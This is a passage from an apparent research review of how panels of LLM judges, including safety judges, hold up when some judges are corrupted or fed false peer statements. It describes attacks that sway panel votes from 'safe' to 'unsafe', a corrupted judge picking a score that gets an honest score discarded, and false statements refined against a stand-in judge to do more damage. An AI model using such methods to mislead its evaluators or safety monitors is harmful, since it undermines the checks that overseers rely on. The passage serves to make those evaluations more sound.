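| Shu | Yes | No | One genuine statement | One false statement | With and without a filter |

None of these studies compares the mean with a median after honest judges have revised alongside corrupted ones. Combining rows can't provide this comparison, because Song and colleagues' judges scored essays and Lee and colleagues' agents solved problems. A difference between their results could come from the task, the models or the attack.

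Hu and Qu come closest to showing how hostile influence affects a vote, but their false peers don't vote, and every judge sees six of them. That is much more pressure than a minority of corrupted judges could usually exert. When Hu and Qu varied the number of false peers, just one raised the rate at which judges switched from "safe" to "unsafe" by about 12 points.

### Design errors that mislead

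Researchers should compare the panel with its best individual judge rather than its average judge. They should choose that judge using separate items, so that luck on the test items doesn't inflate its score.

The two kinds of panel also have to use the same models. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, a debating panel's scores ranged from 4.4 points below a single judge's to 8.5 points above across six benchmarks. But the single judge was a different variant of the model, so the paper warns that these differences don't isolate the effect of debate. Parser failures can also change scores. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* argues that researchers can't attribute a change in scores after a debate to the discussion unless they log parsing errors and fallback values.

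Those failures also raise the corruption rate above its nominal value if hostile scores overwrite them, as in Acharya and colleagues' tests. If a judge fails naturally on a fraction $f$ of items and the experiment corrupts a fraction $r$ of the rest, the true rate is $f+(1-f)r$. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma on HelpSteer 3, where $f$ was 33%, the true rate was about 40% when the nominal rate was 10%.

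Corrupted scores should stay within the scale, since values far outside it exaggerate the mean's weakness.

Testing a robust aggregation rule against an attacker that ignores the rule can overstate how safe it is. Suppose four honest judges give 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the panel discards the score farthest from the mean before averaging the rest. If a corrupted judge reports 1, the panel discards that score and the result is 7, the honest judges' average. If it reports 6 instead, the panel discards the honest 8 and the result drops to 6.5. Shu found that refining the false statements against a stand-in judge made them 1.28 times as damaging, but the filter's success was reported against the unrefined statements.

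Measured robustness also depends on the direction of the attack. When Hu and Qu's judges had disagreed with a label, they went on to adopt it 75% of the time if it was "unsafe" and 17% of the time if it was "safe". False peers raised the panel's rate of missed harmful items only from 6.3% to 7.7%. The same panel would therefore have looked robust in a test that pushed only towards "safe".

Finally, a reference produced by a model similar to the judges hides the errors they share. If the judges and the reference model make the same mistake on 10 of 100 items, all ten count as correct. This is a risk when judges similar to GPT-4 are tested on UltraFeedback, whose reference scores come from GPT-4. Including a judge from the same model family as a candidate also affects verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that a four-judge panel with one such judge disagreed with a panel balanced across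 families on 18.5% of comparisons.

The reference must also be accurate on the manipulated answers, where a model is least reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels of responses produced under attack, and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. People had labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so these were harder than typical cases. Even so, part of the reported success of many attacks came from judges mistaking harmless responses for harmful ones. Human graders should therefore score the manipulated answers, because a manipulation that misleads both the panel and a model-made reference would appear to cause no loss of accuracy.
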